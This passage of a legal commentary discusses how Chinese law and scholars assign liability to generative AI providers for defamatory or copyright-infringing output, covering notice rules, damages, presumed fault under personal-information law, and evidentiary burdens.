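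Xu would accept chat records and screenshots as a way of locating the harmful content, and would let people other than the victim send the notice, whereas Article 7 provides only for notice from the victim. Xu's version suits chatbots better, because each user sees a separate answer and the victim may be the last to hear of a harmful one. He also explains that a website deletes an existing post, while an AI provider has to prevent the same content from appearing again. Xu would limit this duty in time and adjust it to the business model and the state of the technology. If the provider cannot reproduce the harmful answer, it must at least tell the person who complained.

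Xu Wei argued in 2025 that damages should be low and should not usually cover distress, because the provider is merely negligent and a chatbot conversation reaches few people. He would replace apologies with corrections sent to the users who saw the false content. The Nanjing court agreed with him about damages but ordered an apology. His point about limited reach is weak in Li's case, because Baidu showed its answer to people who searched for Li's name, who probably included Li's clients.

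Xiong Qi of Huazhong University of Science and Technology discusses copyright in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* (2025). He complains that Chinese regulations do not clearly separate supplying content from supplying a service. In his view, an AI platform is still a network service provider under existing law, and courts should apply the rules for hosting services by analogy. He adds that if a particular prompt consistently reproduces infringing content, the necessary measures may include changing the model's parameters, a test that would also be useful outside copyright.

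The Opinions treat copyright more flexibly than Xue does. They base liability on a party's control and duty of care, taking into account who supplied the training data and who profited. They leave open whether AI output can have copyright and how the law should treat training on works without permission.

Zhu Xiaofeng, of the Central University of Finance and Economics, departs furthest from the notice rule. In *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* (2026), he accepts ordinary fault liability as the general rule for false information about people, but presumes fault where the wrongdoer is a processor of personal information. The company would then have to prove it had been careful. In the example, this would help the lawyer from 1 March onward, because he could not realistically find out how the company had trained and tested its model.

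Article 3 of the Opinions leaves room for Zhu's view because it preserves presumed fault where a statute provides for it, as the Personal Information Protection Law does. Whether that law applies depends on whether a company processes a person's information when its model generates a false claim that he was sentenced to prison. Article 9 of the Generative AI Measures suggests that the company does, because it gives providers a processor's responsibility where personal information is involved. Nearly every false accusation includes a name, so if courts accept this reading, presumed fault will become the normal rule in these cases and Article 7 will matter much less. A court would have to choose between presumed fault and Article 7 if someone sued under the Personal Information Protection Law without having complained beforehand.

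Such a court would also need technical evidence of how often the model produces the false claim. If the same question produces it most of the time, the company could have found it through testing, which supports liability from the first answer. If it appears once in ten thousand runs, it is more reasonable to impose liability only after a complaint. The company holds the logs and the model needed to measure this. In copyright cases, the Opinions require a developer who denies infringement to produce evidence about its training data and how the model works, but Article 7 doesn't require this in reputation cases.
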